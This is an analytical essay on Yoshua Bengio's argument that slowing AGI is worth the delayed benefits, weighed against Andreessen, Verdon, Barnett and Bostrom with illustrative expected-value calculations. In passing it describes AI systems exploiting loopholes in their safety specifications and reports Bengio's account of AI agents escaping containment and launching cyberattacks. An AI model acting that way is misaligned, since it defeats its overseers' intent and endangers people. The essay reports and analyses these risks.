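# Bengio's reply to the objection that delaying AGI forgoes its benefits

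## The objection and Bengio's reply, step by step

Artificial intelligence may speed up medical progress and make the world far richer, so some people conclude that every year of delay in building it means lives lost and wealth forgone. Others reply that the same systems could kill everyone or end democracy, and that slowing down is worth the delay in benefits. Yoshua Bengio gave a short version of this reply in July 2024.

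Bengio is a professor at the Université de Montréal. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for work on deep learning, the technique behind today's AI systems. After ChatGPT came out in late 2022, he shifted his focus to the dangers of AI, and he now chairs the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on advanced AI.

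### The essay and its terms

Bengio answers the objection in one paragraph of a long essay, *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. He wrote the essay after a year of public debates, many of them with LeCun, whose views on the subject are very different. Each part addresses one group of doubters, under headings such as "For those who think that international treaties will not work". The reply is to those who want to "accelerate AI capabilities research and not delay benefits of AGI". Capabilities research lets AI systems do more, whereas safety research aims to keep them under control.

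Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches human experts at basically any cognitive task, and superintelligence (ASI) is AI that surpasses them. Bengio leaves out problems that require physical action. He also sets aside whether such a machine would be conscious or would think as people do, since the risk depends on what it can achieve.

An accelerationist is someone who holds that AI capabilities should advance as fast as possible, or at least faster than now. Bengio is replying to this policy position, not to effective accelerationism (e/acc), the online movement that the word often brings to mind. That movement began in 2022 and made accelerating technology its creed. Bengio never mentions it, and many accelerationists have nothing to do with it. A cancer patient, for example, could hold this position without having heard of e/acc.

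### The argument

In the order in which Bengio makes them, the moves are these:

1. Future AI may bring amazing benefits, and slowing capabilities research might mean forfeiting extraordinary growth. Bengio concedes that this is "well possible".
2. Anyone who decides rationally has to weigh the pros and the cons of every option.
3. Suppose that AI quickly doubled human life expectancy. If the price is a risk that everyone dies, or that people lose their freedom and democracy, "the accelerationist bet is not worth much".
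4. So it may be better to slow down, find the cure for cancer "a bit later", and invest in research on controlling the risks.
5. Many of those who argue for speed are very rich people and corporate lobbies who profit from it, while the risk falls on everyone.
6. For ordinary citizens and for public policy, prudence is "clearly preferable" once one adds up risks and benefits.
7. There is a possible path on which safety research, regulation and treaties keep AI under control and people still reap the benefits, a path that Bengio says several international summits have endorsed.

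Bengio's argument rests mainly on comparing a doubled lifespan with everyone dying. He picks a benefit larger than anything accelerationists can promise with confidence and argues that even this would not justify the risk. His remark about vested interests explains why some people might favour taking the risk anyway, but it has no bearing on whether they are right.

Bengio also becomes more confident as the paragraph goes on. He says midway through that slowing down "may be worthwhile" and a few sentences later that it is "clearly preferable", though he adds only the charge about money in between. He doesn't show how he weighed the considerations to reach the stronger conclusion.

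### What the paragraph leaves out

Weighing the benefits of AGI against the risk of extinction requires a probability, and Bengio's paragraph doesn't give one. A doubled lifespan is clearly not worth a 30% chance of extinction, but most people would probably accept a one-in-a-billion chance, as they accept small risks of death from surgery. Bengio also doesn't say how long the delay would last. "A bit later" could mean two years or thirty, and people would keep dying of cancer during that time.

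Bengio also assumes, without arguing for it, that research during the delay would lower the risk. If AGI built after a ten-year pause were exactly as dangerous as AGI built now, the pause would give us ten more years of ordinary life before we faced the same risk. Those years would be worth something, but much less than safety.

Bengio implies that AI's benefits would still be attainable after a delay. In his example the cure for cancer comes later, and on the possible path he describes, people still enjoy what AI has to offer. The example would no longer describe the choice if a slowdown became a permanent ban. Many readers add the premise that extinction, unlike delay, is irreversible. This is a natural reading, but Bengio never uses the word "irreversible".

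### Premises from elsewhere in Bengio's writing

Other parts of the essay supply some of the missing pieces. Near the start, Bengio calls it an "indisputable fact" that nobody knows how to make AGI or superintelligence behave as its developers intend. He later describes one way control could fail. Developers give an AI a goal and a safety specification, a necessarily approximate description in ordinary language of what it must not do. This works if the AI can easily achieve the goal within the specification. Otherwise, it has to search for a way to satisfy both, and it tends to find interpretations that follow the letter of the instructions but defeat their purpose. Companies' lawyers do the same with laws, and legislators then close the loopholes, but Bengio doubts that people would get many chances to fix a superintelligence's instructions.

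Bengio thinks that knowing how to control a superintelligence would solve only half of the problem, because the world would still lack institutions to stop a company or government from using it to dominate everyone else. He also thinks the technical problem would be less pressing if countries cooperated perfectly, because they could apply the precautionary principle, the rule that a plausible risk of grave harm justifies protective action before anyone has proved the harm. They would not run experiments with a non-trivial risk of producing an uncontrolled AGI.

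Bengio also places the burden of proof on those who deny the danger. Because the basic case for danger is compelling and the stakes are high, he wants very strong evidence before anyone concludes that there is nothing to worry about. This is a good answer to the deniers, but it doesn't settle the matter for an accelerationist who puts the danger at 2% and thinks the cures are worth the risk. Bengio needs numbers to answer that person, and he offers only a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction-level harm.

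About a year earlier he had at least written down how one might calculate such a figure. Bengio's *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, a series of questions and answers on his website, invites readers to put probabilities on four statements, all on the assumption that regulation does not change:

- A: within ten years people will know how to build a superhuman AI that a midsize company can afford.
- B: given A, someone will deliberately tell such an AI to do something catastrophic.
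- C: given A, someone will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals people did not intend.
- D: even so, existing defences will protect humanity.

The risk of catastrophe is then roughly

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)).

The middle factor is the chance that at least one of the two triggers occurs, assuming they are independent. With invented values of 50% for A, 20% each for B and C, and 90% for D, the result is 0.5 × 0.36 × 0.1, or 1.8%. Bengio supplied no values and suggested averaging many experts' answers.

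In the formula, delaying A changes little if the other terms stay the same, because the same danger then arrives later. A slowdown reduces the risk if it leads to better defences, or to AI systems that are less likely to go astray when someone instructs them carelessly. Bengio gives a reason to expect this: if machine intelligence grows slowly enough, people and their institutions have a chance to adapt. The 2024 essay adds that laws, regulators and treaties take years, if not decades, to set up. Both points make it plausible that time helps, but neither shows how much would be enough.

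Bengio also replied in the 2023 FAQ that existing AI systems were already safe and could be very useful, and that people would have to reduce the downside of more advanced systems before they could enjoy the upside, as they had with earlier technologies. He counted severe damage to human rights and democracy as a catastrophe, alongside mass death, which is why freedom appears next to survival in the later paragraph.

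### From a weighing to a threshold

Since 2024 Bengio has increasingly argued instead that even a small risk of catastrophe is too high. In a *Wall Street Journal* interview quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez's *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines* (2025), he said of extinction and the destruction of democracy that with "only a 1% chance it could happen, it's not acceptable". He told Rob Wiblin of the podcast 80,000 Hours that nobody can be sure the AI companies' present safety methods will fail, but that this is not enough assurance for him. He wants his children to have a future and a democracy to live in, and for him personally a 1% chance of a very bad outcome is already too much.

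This threshold works differently from the weighing in the essay. Let G be what the world gains if AI comes early and all goes well, L what it loses in a catastrophe, and p the probability of catastrophe, and suppose for simplicity that waiting is safe. Someone who weighs the gain against the loss will go ahead when (1 − p) × G is greater than p × L, which means when p is below G / (G + L). The larger the gain, the more risk they accept. A fixed limit of 1% stays the same whether AI would double the human lifespan or only improve office software.

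The two methods can give the same answer. If a catastrophe is 99 times as bad as early AI is good, weighing the two gives a limit of exactly 1%. Bengio's stated reason for his limit, that such events are "so bad", may rest on a judgement of this kind. But he has not given a ratio, so an accelerationist can fairly ask why the limit is not 0.1% or 3%. Also, if a world without advanced AI faced more than a 1% chance of catastrophe from some other source, the limit would rule out waiting as well as going ahead.

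The number had a precedent in the introduction to the 2024 essay, which called for an "infinitesimal" probability of extinction. The contrast with weighing risks against benefits became explicit in Bengio's conversation with 80,000 Hours. Wiblin compared an improvement of 40 percentage points in humanity's chances with a further step that would take the remaining risk from 10% to zero, and reckoned the further step a quarter as valuable. Bengio answered that on a logarithmic scale it is "infinitely better". Wiblin was counting expected outcomes, where every percentage point has the same value. On Bengio's scale, halving a risk has the same value whether it starts at 50% or at 1%, and the value of eliminating it has no upper limit. He added that people should pursue both kinds of improvement.

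### LawZero and the calls to slow down

Bengio has become more hopeful about a technical solution. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that works on AI that is safe by design. Goldman reported in *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix* (2026) that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the previous year. He told her that three years earlier he had felt "desperate" and had no idea how to fix the problem.

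LawZero's project is called Scientist AI. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that developers would train it on much the same text as current models, but would label most sentences only as things that somebody said. They would label a much smaller set as true, such as mathematical theorems with computer-checked proofs and the outputs of computer programs. The system learns to put a probability on statements in plain language by finding the hypotheses that best explain all of this material. Bengio thinks it would acquire no goals of its own, because its training depends on how well it accounts for past data and never on the effects of its answers. Companies could first use it as a guardrail on ordinary AI agents, to estimate the chance that a proposed action does harm and block the action if the chance is too high. Bengio said society should decide where to set that limit, according to the kind of harm,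 so his own 1% looks more like a personal standard than a rule he would impose.

This adds to the cancer example a specific piece of research that the extra time would allow, which was missing in 2024. Bengio thinks the work will take much less than a decade, but there was still little evidence for that when he spoke to Wiblin. He had not yet published the mathematics, and LawZero planned to demonstrate the approach either on small models or by further training existing ones, and the latter would forfeit the mathematical guarantee. He also conceded to Goldman that few researchers who worry about catastrophic risk share his confidence. Even so, the governments of Canada and Germany have given LawZero 300 million Canadian dollars, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

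By that autumn his public statements had become more urgent and more concrete. *Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum* (2026) describes a meeting at UN headquarters where he said that "if capabilities continue and we don't solve alignment", it is "almost certain" that some AIs will be smart enough to get through human defences. Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. Bengio is both optimistic and alarmed because he believes that a solution exists but that the companies will not wait for it.

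In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, given on 23 September 2026, Bengio said that AI agents had escaped containment and launched coordinated cyberattacks, contrary to their instructions. He noted that the companies say they would slow down if they could, and replied, "They can." He did not expect them to, so he asked for licences like those in medicine, aviation and nuclear energy, compulsory liability insurance, and a rule that developers must show independent experts that a system is safe to train as well as to deploy. That rule would make the essay's burden of proof a legal requirement.

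Bengio's article in *Transformer* two weeks later, *'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'* (2026), contains a stronger sentence: "No level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable." It is unclear whose view this is. The sentence comes just after Bengio's remark that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had given the Council speeches very similar to his own, and just before a line he attributes to Altman, so he may be summarising what all three said. In his own speech, he made a similar demand, asking the Council to agree that nobody should develop an AI system that "could cause large-scale harm", though he did not speak of levels of risk. Taken literally, the sentence would permanently forbid any advanced AI, including whatever LawZero builds, because no engineer can reduce a risk to exactly zero. The 1% limit is looser, and it is the one Bengio has clearly given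 as his own. He wrote in the same article that LawZero and groups like it lack time and people, but he did not tell the Security Council how much time he wants.

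## Estimating what a delay would cost

The best-known statement of what would be lost through a delay is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) by Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who earlier co-wrote Mosaic, an early web browser, and founded Netscape. The manifesto was published nine months before Bengio's essay and states the objection much more bluntly than Bengio does.

### Lives

Andreessen calls AI a "universal problem solver" and thinks medicine is in the "stone age" compared with what people and machines could achieve together. He expects AI to fix causes of death including car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. So he believes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that preventing an AI that would have saved people is "a form of murder".

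The word "murder" is open to dispute. Someone who holds a gun to a surgeon's head harms the patient on the table, while a scientist who retires a year before finding a cure harms nobody, and a law that slows AI research has something in common with both. Bengio doesn't need to settle this, because he wants every pro and con weighed, and that includes deaths during a delay, whatever we call them. If slowing AI down can be murder, rushing it can be too, and a commentator in Fortune (2023) asked about the lives that AI could end. Andreessen doesn't estimate those deaths, and he writes that people "will always be the masters of technology", which assumes away the risk that worries Bengio.

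About 170,000 people die every day from all causes, a figure from Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). Over a year that makes 170,000 × 365, or about 62 million. A year's delay would cost that many lives if AGI ended all death on the day it arrived, so the figure is a ceiling. A more realistic estimate is

deaths per year of delay ≈ 62 million × s × r,

where s is the share of deaths that AGI's treatments would eventually prevent, and r is the fraction of a delay in AGI that turns into a delay in treatments.

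The share s is below 1 because some people would still die in accidents and wars, and some diseases may resist very good medicine. The fraction r is harder to think about. New treatments need trials, factories and clinics, which could easily take ten years, but this lag alone doesn't reduce the number of deaths caused by a delay. If AGI and everything after it come a year later, the same number of people miss out, only ten years further on. The lag can reduce the number because it gives ordinary medicine ten years to find some of the same cures. Also, if laboratories and hospitals are already working through a queue of candidates, they can continue while AGI is delayed. With invented values of 50% for both s and r, a year's delay leads to 15.5 million deaths, a quarter of the ceiling.

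Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists for *AI in Science*, a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. The scientists said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection. Hall contrasts mathematics, where formal rules are enough to check a proof, with biology, where someone has to make a protein and test its predicted function in a living system. James Zou of Stanford, who builds automated laboratories, told Hall that automation so far works mostly for some chemistry experiments and gets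 much harder with animals.

This suggests that r is below 1 for medicine, but not how far below. More ideas help little while earlier ones still await laboratory testing. Google and its partners recruited the scientists through online panels, which may have attracted heavy users of AI, who probably accumulate untested ideas fastest. The survey also concerns today's AI. Bengio's definition of AGI leaves out physical work, but he expects that an AGI with a robotics researcher's skills would speed up robotics, and better robots could clear the backlog. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) surveyed academics enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers, and 98% of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. Yet the paper, which comes from OpenAI, warns that faster work on some tasks may achieve little overall if other essential tasks remain slow.

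The commentator in Fortune also asked whether anyone seriously wants to slow AI in science and medicine. Bengio's paragraph is about capabilities research in general. If a slowdown spared the specialised models biologists already use, r would fall further.

### Growth

Andreessen believes that "everything good is downstream of growth". He argues that technology is the only source of growth that can last, because populations are shrinking and natural resources are limited. Codreanu made a more modest claim to Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*: scientific discovery drives much of economic growth, so if AI advances science, it will increase growth too. Bengio doesn't dispute that the sums are large. His essay mentions estimates that the present value at stake is in the quadrillions of dollars.

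Output per person in the United States has grown by roughly 2% a year over the last 150 years. Suppose AGI raised this to 10%. A one-year delay would then leave people about 7% poorer at every later date than they would otherwise have been, because 1.02 / 1.10 is about 0.93. They would reach each level of wealth nine or ten months later.

This is a lot of money, but people who survive the delay still get the benefits eventually, while those who die during it don't. The deaths are therefore the more serious loss for Bengio to address. Growth also saves lives, especially in poor countries, but the 62 million already includes deaths from poverty, so adding those deaths separately would count them twice.

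Andreessen also argues from history that the precautionary principle would have prevented "virtually all progress since man first harnessed fire". He blames it for the world's failure to build enough nuclear power, which he considers perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in his lifetime. The nuclear example is a good one, because people tend to underestimate the harm caution does when nobody can identify who an unbuilt power station would have saved from coal smoke. But Bengio applies the principle only to experiments that could produce an uncontrolled AGI. Fire was different, because an accident could destroy one camp, but the neighbours could learn from it.

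### The e/acc doctrine

Andreessen and Bengio want much the same things for people, such as long lives, prosperity and freedom. Andreessen expects machines to work for humans, and he would like there to be at least 50 billion of us. But the first name on his list of "patron saints" is @BasedBeffJezos, the online name of Guillaume Verdon, whose doctrine is more radical. The podcast Bankless introduced Verdon as a physicist, a founding father of e/acc and the founder of the AI start-up Extropic.

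In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Verdon bases the doctrine on physics. According to the theory of dissipative adaptation, matter tends to rearrange itself to draw energy from its surroundings and use it to preserve and copy its own structure. Verdon infers that the universe favours futures in which matter captures more and more free energy (energy that can do work). In this view, life is one result and intelligence is another, because intelligence helps living things find resources. Verdon treats companies, states and whole economies as larger organisms that compete in the same way. E/acc aims to follow this "will of the universe" and speed it up. The movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and Verdon thinks intelligence will have to move into non-biological forms to spread to the stars.

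Bengio's argument cannot persuade someone who judges outcomes by how much intelligence there is and how much energy it captures. Bengio considers everyone dying about the worst possible outcome, but by this measure the death of every human need not be a loss at all, provided that machines carry on and capture more energy. Verdon doesn't call for human extinction, and he cares to some extent about what comes after us, since he argues that unconscious "zombie" intelligences would lose out to conscious ones. But an estimate that AGI has a 30% chance of killing everyone would not be a reason to wait by his measure.

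A reader replied to Verdon under the notes with a story about a doctor who could treat your mother's cancer but declines, because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the soil. The doctor may be right about ecology, but that is no reason to let her die. Verdon's physics could likewise be right about what tends to happen without establishing what anyone should want. It also offers little guidance on speed. A chemist can use thermodynamics to work out which way a reaction can run, but not how fast, so even if the universe favoured superintelligence, that would be no reason to build it this decade rather than the next.

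Elsewhere in the essay, Bengio warns that a few people who might "value intelligence over humanity" could deliberately give a powerful AI the goal of preserving itself. He doesn't discuss such people in his reply to the accelerationists, which leaves that reply incomplete. But he is writing about ordinary citizens and public policy, and few citizens would accept their own deaths in exchange for a more energetic universe.

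Verdon has a second argument that doesn't depend on his values. He thinks governments are bad at steering complicated systems, because they act on crude models and poor information, and that competition among many different approaches finds better answers. He cites the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that the average fitness of a population rises faster the more its members differ in fitness. This is a reasonable case against regulating most products, because when one company's bad idea fails and another's good idea succeeds, the rest can copy the good one. But selection works only if others survive the failures, and if one company's AI kills everyone, there will be no careful companies left to replace it.

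### Barnett's argument about replacement

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett accepts that well-being is what matters but questions how much of it human extinction would destroy. Barnett is criticizing an argument for delay that is common among effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good. They argue that the future could contain an astronomical number of good lives. Extinction would prevent all of them, whereas a delay would only postpone them a little, so even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction is worth a long wait. This reasoning sounds utilitarian, meaning that it aims at the greatest total well-being, whoever enjoys it.

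Barnett replies that this reasoning holds for an asteroid but not for AI. A large enough asteroid would end civilisation and prevent everything that might have followed. AIs that replaced humans could go on to build a civilisation of their own, and if they were conscious or had preferences that mattered, a utilitarian would have to count their lives as well. The loss might then be small or zero. Anyone who still thinks that even a small risk of human extinction outweighs everything else seems to be attached to the human species for its own sake, which is not a utilitarian reason.

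He concedes that it would still be terrible for the people who were killed, and that a utilitarian could consistently argue for delay by showing that AI successors would be unconscious or would suffer. But he complains that people seldom make that argument or support it with evidence.

Some of Barnett's critics thought the burden of proof was on him, because the claim that a civilisation of AIs would be worth as much as ours is a very strong one. Barnett said that nobody has good evidence either way, so we should suspend judgement. But not knowing is itself a reason to wait, since people could use the time to find out what AIs value and whether they are conscious, and could hardly reverse the replacement afterwards. Other critics pointed out that the AIs most likely to seize power by force are probably among the worse possible successors. Barnett replied to the argument for waiting that delay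 has downsides too, and that making AI serve human interests is not the same as making the future better for everyone in it.

I find another defence of Bengio more convincing, which is that people alive now want humanity to continue. The critic who made this point was not defending him.

If a virus made everyone infertile, most people would be horrified, even though it would shorten nobody's life. Respecting their wish for humanity to continue doesn't require any prejudice in favour of our species, because AIs that nobody has built have no competing wishes. Barnett objected that people save very little for distant descendants. But one person's savings have almost no effect on whether humanity survives, so we can learn little from them about how much people care.

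Bengio writes about all of us dying or losing our freedom, which would be a disaster for people alive today whatever the machines did next, so his paragraph doesn't rely on how vast the future could be. Barnett's argument is therefore strongest against the claim that any risk of extinction, however small, justifies any delay.

Barnett's other point applies to Bengio directly, because it concerns people who already exist. Suppose AI has a 2% chance of killing everyone and a ten-year pause would halve it. Barnett reckons that about 68 million people would die in each of those years, or 680 million altogether. That is 8.3% of the world's population, compared with a reduction in risk of one percentage point. The calculation assumes that AI would have saved all of them, so it sets both s and r at 1. With both at 50%, the loss falls to about 2% of the population, which is still more than the reduction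 in risk. One critic granted that a pause is bad for people alive today if it lowers the risk by less than about one percentage point a year, but expected a larger reduction.

### Who profits from speed

Bengio supports his charge about vested interests with the idea of an externality, a harm that someone's activity does to other people. An oil company keeps the profit from selling fuel, while the whole world bears the damage to the climate. His other example is thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects around 1960. It fits less well because the victims were the children of the company's own customers, not the world at large, but it does show a company selling a product before anyone had tested it properly. Delay also saved people in the United States, where the drug regulator had held up thalidomide's approval.

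Andreessen answers this well by arguing that benefits are external too. He cites the economist William Nordhaus, who found that innovators capture only about 2% of the value their technologies create, with the rest going to everyone else. If so, companies might be developing AI too slowly rather than too fast.

By the earlier rule, the world should go ahead if (1 − p) × G is greater than p × L, where G is the gain, L is the loss and p is the probability of the loss. Ignoring development costs, a company that receives 2% of the gain and bears a share c of the loss will go ahead if (1 − p) × 0.02 × G is greater than p × c × L. The two conditions agree only if c is also 2%. In an extinction, the deaths of the company's owners and staff would make up 2% of the total only if there were about 160 million of them. The real number is far smaller, so the company will accept risks that the world should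 refuse, even though most of the benefit goes to other people.

This is a good reason to distrust the companies' own weighing of risks and benefits, but it doesn't refute the objection. Andreessen invests in technology and, as TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Netscape founder Marc Andreessen* puts it, has "fully committed to AI". Verdon runs an AI company, and Barnett has since co-founded one, Mechanize. But 62 million people die each year regardless of who points it out, and Bostrom, a philosopher who doesn't run an AI company, also bases his case on those deaths. Some heads of AI companies now say they favour slowing down, though their financial interest would suggest the opposite. Bengio's own non-profit receives public money because governments take the dangers seriously, and that is no reason to dismiss what he says about them.

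## Comparing the cost of delay with the risk of catastrophe

Bostrom has weighed the cost of delay against the risk of catastrophe, as Bengio asks, and he mostly favors moving quickly. He counts only people who are alive today, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. An impersonal view would also count everyone who might live later. He argues that, for people alive today, building superintelligence is more like risky heart surgery than Russian roulette, because the patient may die during the operation but will die of the disease without it.

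### Launching now or never

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence at once and never launching it. Without it, he gives the average living person another 40 years. With it, he supposes that medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which works out at about 1,400 more years. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when

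(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means when x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

The same formula applies to Bengio's example of breakthroughs that double life expectancy. If he means that the average person's remaining years go from 40 to 80, the break-even risk is 1 − 40/80, or 50%. If he means that the whole lifespan doubles, from about 73 years to 146, the average person has about 113 years left and the break-even risk is 65%. So for someone who cares only about how many years they can expect to live, the bet in his example is a good one unless the risk is very high.

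Most people do not think about their lives in this way. Bostrom himself remarks that few would accept a coin flip that either doubles their remaining lifespan or kills them immediately, which is Bengio's bet at the break-even point. Bostrom models this reluctance by making each extra year of life worth a little less than the one before. In his middle case, which he takes from health economics, the value of a life is proportional to its length raised to the power of 0.74. For the simple choice above, this lowers the break-even risk only from 50% to 40% for a doubled lifespan, and from 97% to 93% for 1,400 years.

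Many people would also refuse a 40% risk, so they must be more reluctant than that. Someone who would accept at most a 5% risk of death to double their remaining years would, on a curve of the same kind, accept at most a 23% risk for 1,400 years. Bengio is probably right that most people would turn down his bet, but an accelerationist who expects medicine to end ageing can offer them a much better one.

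### Launching now or later

Bengio wants to build AGI later, not never, so the patient's question is whether to wait for a better surgeon. Neither he nor Bostrom sets out the following sum, but it needs only three numbers. Let p0 be the risk of catastrophe now, p1 the risk after waiting, and d the share of living people who die in the meantime. If life after success is very long, the few years that people live during the wait hardly matter, and what counts is the chance of reaching the other side. Waiting is better when

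(1 − d) × (1 − p1) > 1 − p0.

About 62 million of the world's 8.3 billion people die each year, so d is about 0.75% for a one-year wait. With p0 at 5%, the figure Bengio cites, that wait is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk below 4.3%, a cut of about 0.7 percentage points. Even a wait that eliminated the risk would be worthwhile only up to a limit. At the present rate, deaths would reach 5% of today's population after 6.7 years, but a fixed group's death rate rises as it ages, so the limit is closer to 6.5 years.

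This assumes that AGI would end all death on arrival. If it would instead prevent a quarter of deaths, as in the earlier illustrative estimate, a year's delay would have to cut the risk of catastrophe by only about 0.2 percentage points to be justified. "A bit later" could then mean a couple of decades, rather than the few years at most that are justified if AGI would end all death.

Bostrom's own assumption counts even more heavily against delay. He uses a constant death rate of 2.5% per year because this gives an average of 40 more years of life. At that rate, a one-year delay must cut a 5% risk of catastrophe by about 2.4 percentage points to be worthwhile, and even eliminating the risk would not justify a delay of more than about two years. But the world's population is young, and most people alive today will die decades from now. A constant rate gets the average right but puts far too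 many deaths in the first few years, which are the years that matter for a short delay.

### How long Bostrom would wait

Bostrom supposes that safety research lowers the risk by a fixed fraction each year. Waiting is then worthwhile until the risk falls to

(m0 − m1) / (m0 + r),

where m0 is the yearly death rate before AGI, m1 the rate after it, and r the continuous rate at which the risk shrinks. With his death rates and a risk that falls by 10% a year, the threshold is about 19%. Someone facing a 5% risk should therefore launch at once, and someone facing 20% should wait eight months.

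He then adds three complications, one on top of the other. Bostrom gives these best waits:

| Assumptions | 5% risk, falling 10% a year | 5% risk, falling 50% a year | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | No wait | 6.8 months | 8.1 months | 9.4 years |
| Plus a 3% yearly discount on the future | No wait | 7.5 months | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
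| Plus life after AGI being twice as good | No wait | No wait | No wait | 6.7 years |
| Plus risk aversion | No wait | 4.4 months | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting lengthens the waits because most of the 1,400 years are far off, so their value shrinks while the danger of dying soon stays the same. A better life after AGI shortens the waits, and risk aversion lengthens them again. Waits are longest when safety research makes slow but real progress, because very fast research is soon finished and research with no hope of success usually gives no reason to wait.

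The death rate matters more than any of these. Bostrom's first model uses an annual rate of 2.5%, but the actual rate is 0.75%. Using the actual rate lengthens the wait from eight months to about eleven years if the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, and from under seven months to 2.4 years if the risk is 5% and halves each year. Population ageing would shorten both waits somewhat. Even so, much of the reason Bostrom's waits are so short is this simplification, not the value of long life. There is still no reason to wait if a 5% risk falls by only a tenth each year.

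The comparison then depends on how fast safety research lowers the risk, which nobody has measured. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan makes this rate the central unknown in a model of an AI company that divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. Gan fits one scenario to the judgements of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. In that scenario, putting all the computing power into safety halves the risk every 2.9 months, a fall of more than 90% a year, so even a short pause is very valuable. But the scenario also starts from a 75% chance of catastrophe if development continues at full speed, and both figures come from forecasters' opinions. Gan points out that if safety research is much less effective, keeping the risk under the same limit could require years of delay.

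### Who gains from waiting

People differ widely from the average. If the risk is again 5%, waiting a year is against the interests of someone so ill that they have a 10% chance of dying this year, even if the wait would make AGI perfectly safe. A healthy 20-year-old, whose yearly risk of death is about 0.07%, gains from the wait if it cuts the risk from AGI by as little as a tenth of a percentage point.

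Bostrom thinks that giving priority to the worst off favours speed, because people who are poor, ill or miserable have less to lose and more to gain, and the old and sick cannot wait for better odds. Poor countries have younger populations, but their people still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries. He rejects the view that a life is full at about 70 and further years add little, which would mean that the young have the most to lose from a failed launch. His reasons are that old age is now full of illnesses that the new medicine would cure, and that old people seem to disagree with the view. In one study of hospital patients aged 80 or more, over two-thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

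Bostrom makes this argument without calculating how much shorter the waits would be. His argument also assumes that the worst off would get the treatments, but they have the least power to insist on it and would be badly placed if AI ended up serving a small ruling group.

The paper shocked people who knew Bostrom as a leading voice on extinction risk. One of them was the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who complains in *Full speed ahead!* (2026) that Bostrom considers how long and how well people live but hardly considers what they want, such as for humanity to continue. Häggström also suspects that the average person would find it absurd to risk everyone's life for a chance to live a thousand years, whatever the odds. He has no survey to show this, but he makes a good point about consent. A heart patient chooses to have surgery, but launching AGI would put everyone at risk, including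 those who refused. Häggström would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree first.

Bostrom told readers with similar complaints that he does not think the person-affecting view is correct, only that it is worth working out as one part of a more complicated ethics. He added that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on future generations. A critic seems right to have answered that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if there are none.

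### Future generations

Bostrom's earlier essay *Astronomical Waste* (2003) reaches the opposite conclusion. In it he takes the impersonal view and, like the effective altruists whom Barnett criticises, would accept a long delay for a small cut in risk. For example, if civilisation could last a billion years, a delay of ten million years would use up 1% of that time, so it would be worth accepting if it cut the risk of extinction by more than one percentage point.

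In a 2013 passage that Häggström quotes, Bostrom wrote that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. That is more than the number of people who die worldwide in a year and a half.

Waiting is still risky on this view, because something else might end civilisation first. The earlier inequality covers this if d now stands for the chance of such a disaster during the wait. If that chance were, for illustration, 0.1% a year, a year's delay would need to cut a 5% risk from AGI by only 0.1 percentage points to be worthwhile, and delays of up to 50 years could be justified. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) takes a similar approach, and Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. So the impersonal view supports waiting only if the world is fairly safe without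 AGI.

### Growth

The economist Charles Jones asked in 2024 how long a society should run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. According to Bostrom's summary, the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

A simplified version with illustrative numbers shows why. Let g be the growth rate, δ the yearly risk of extinction, and v the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Another year of AI is worth having as long as g > δ × v. With growth of 10% and a risk of 1%, society should stop when v reaches 10. Suppose v is 6 today. It rises as people get richer, because another car matters less to them while staying alive matters just as much.

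If every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, v takes 40 years to reach 10, and society accepts a total extinction risk of 33%. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, v reaches 10 in four and a half years, at a total risk of about 4%. Economists disagree about which assumption is closer to the truth, so growth alone is an uncertain argument for acceleration. Jones also found that people should tolerate much more risk if AI also saves lives, because extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra goods.

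### Freedom and democracy

The bet Bengio describes risks both everyone's lives and everyone's freedom, but Bostrom's models include only the risk to lives. Bostrom suggests that the acceptable probability of a misaligned superintelligence could be "plausibly as high as 100%", because such a system might not kill everyone. Bengio would still consider it a catastrophe if people survived under its rule.

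A reader commenting on Bostrom's paper objected that if powerful people align AI to themselves, everyone else could end up in servitude with no way out, which might be worse than death. Another reader replied that there would be no economic reason for servitude once machines did everything better. The first response to this was that people also dominate others because they enjoy it.

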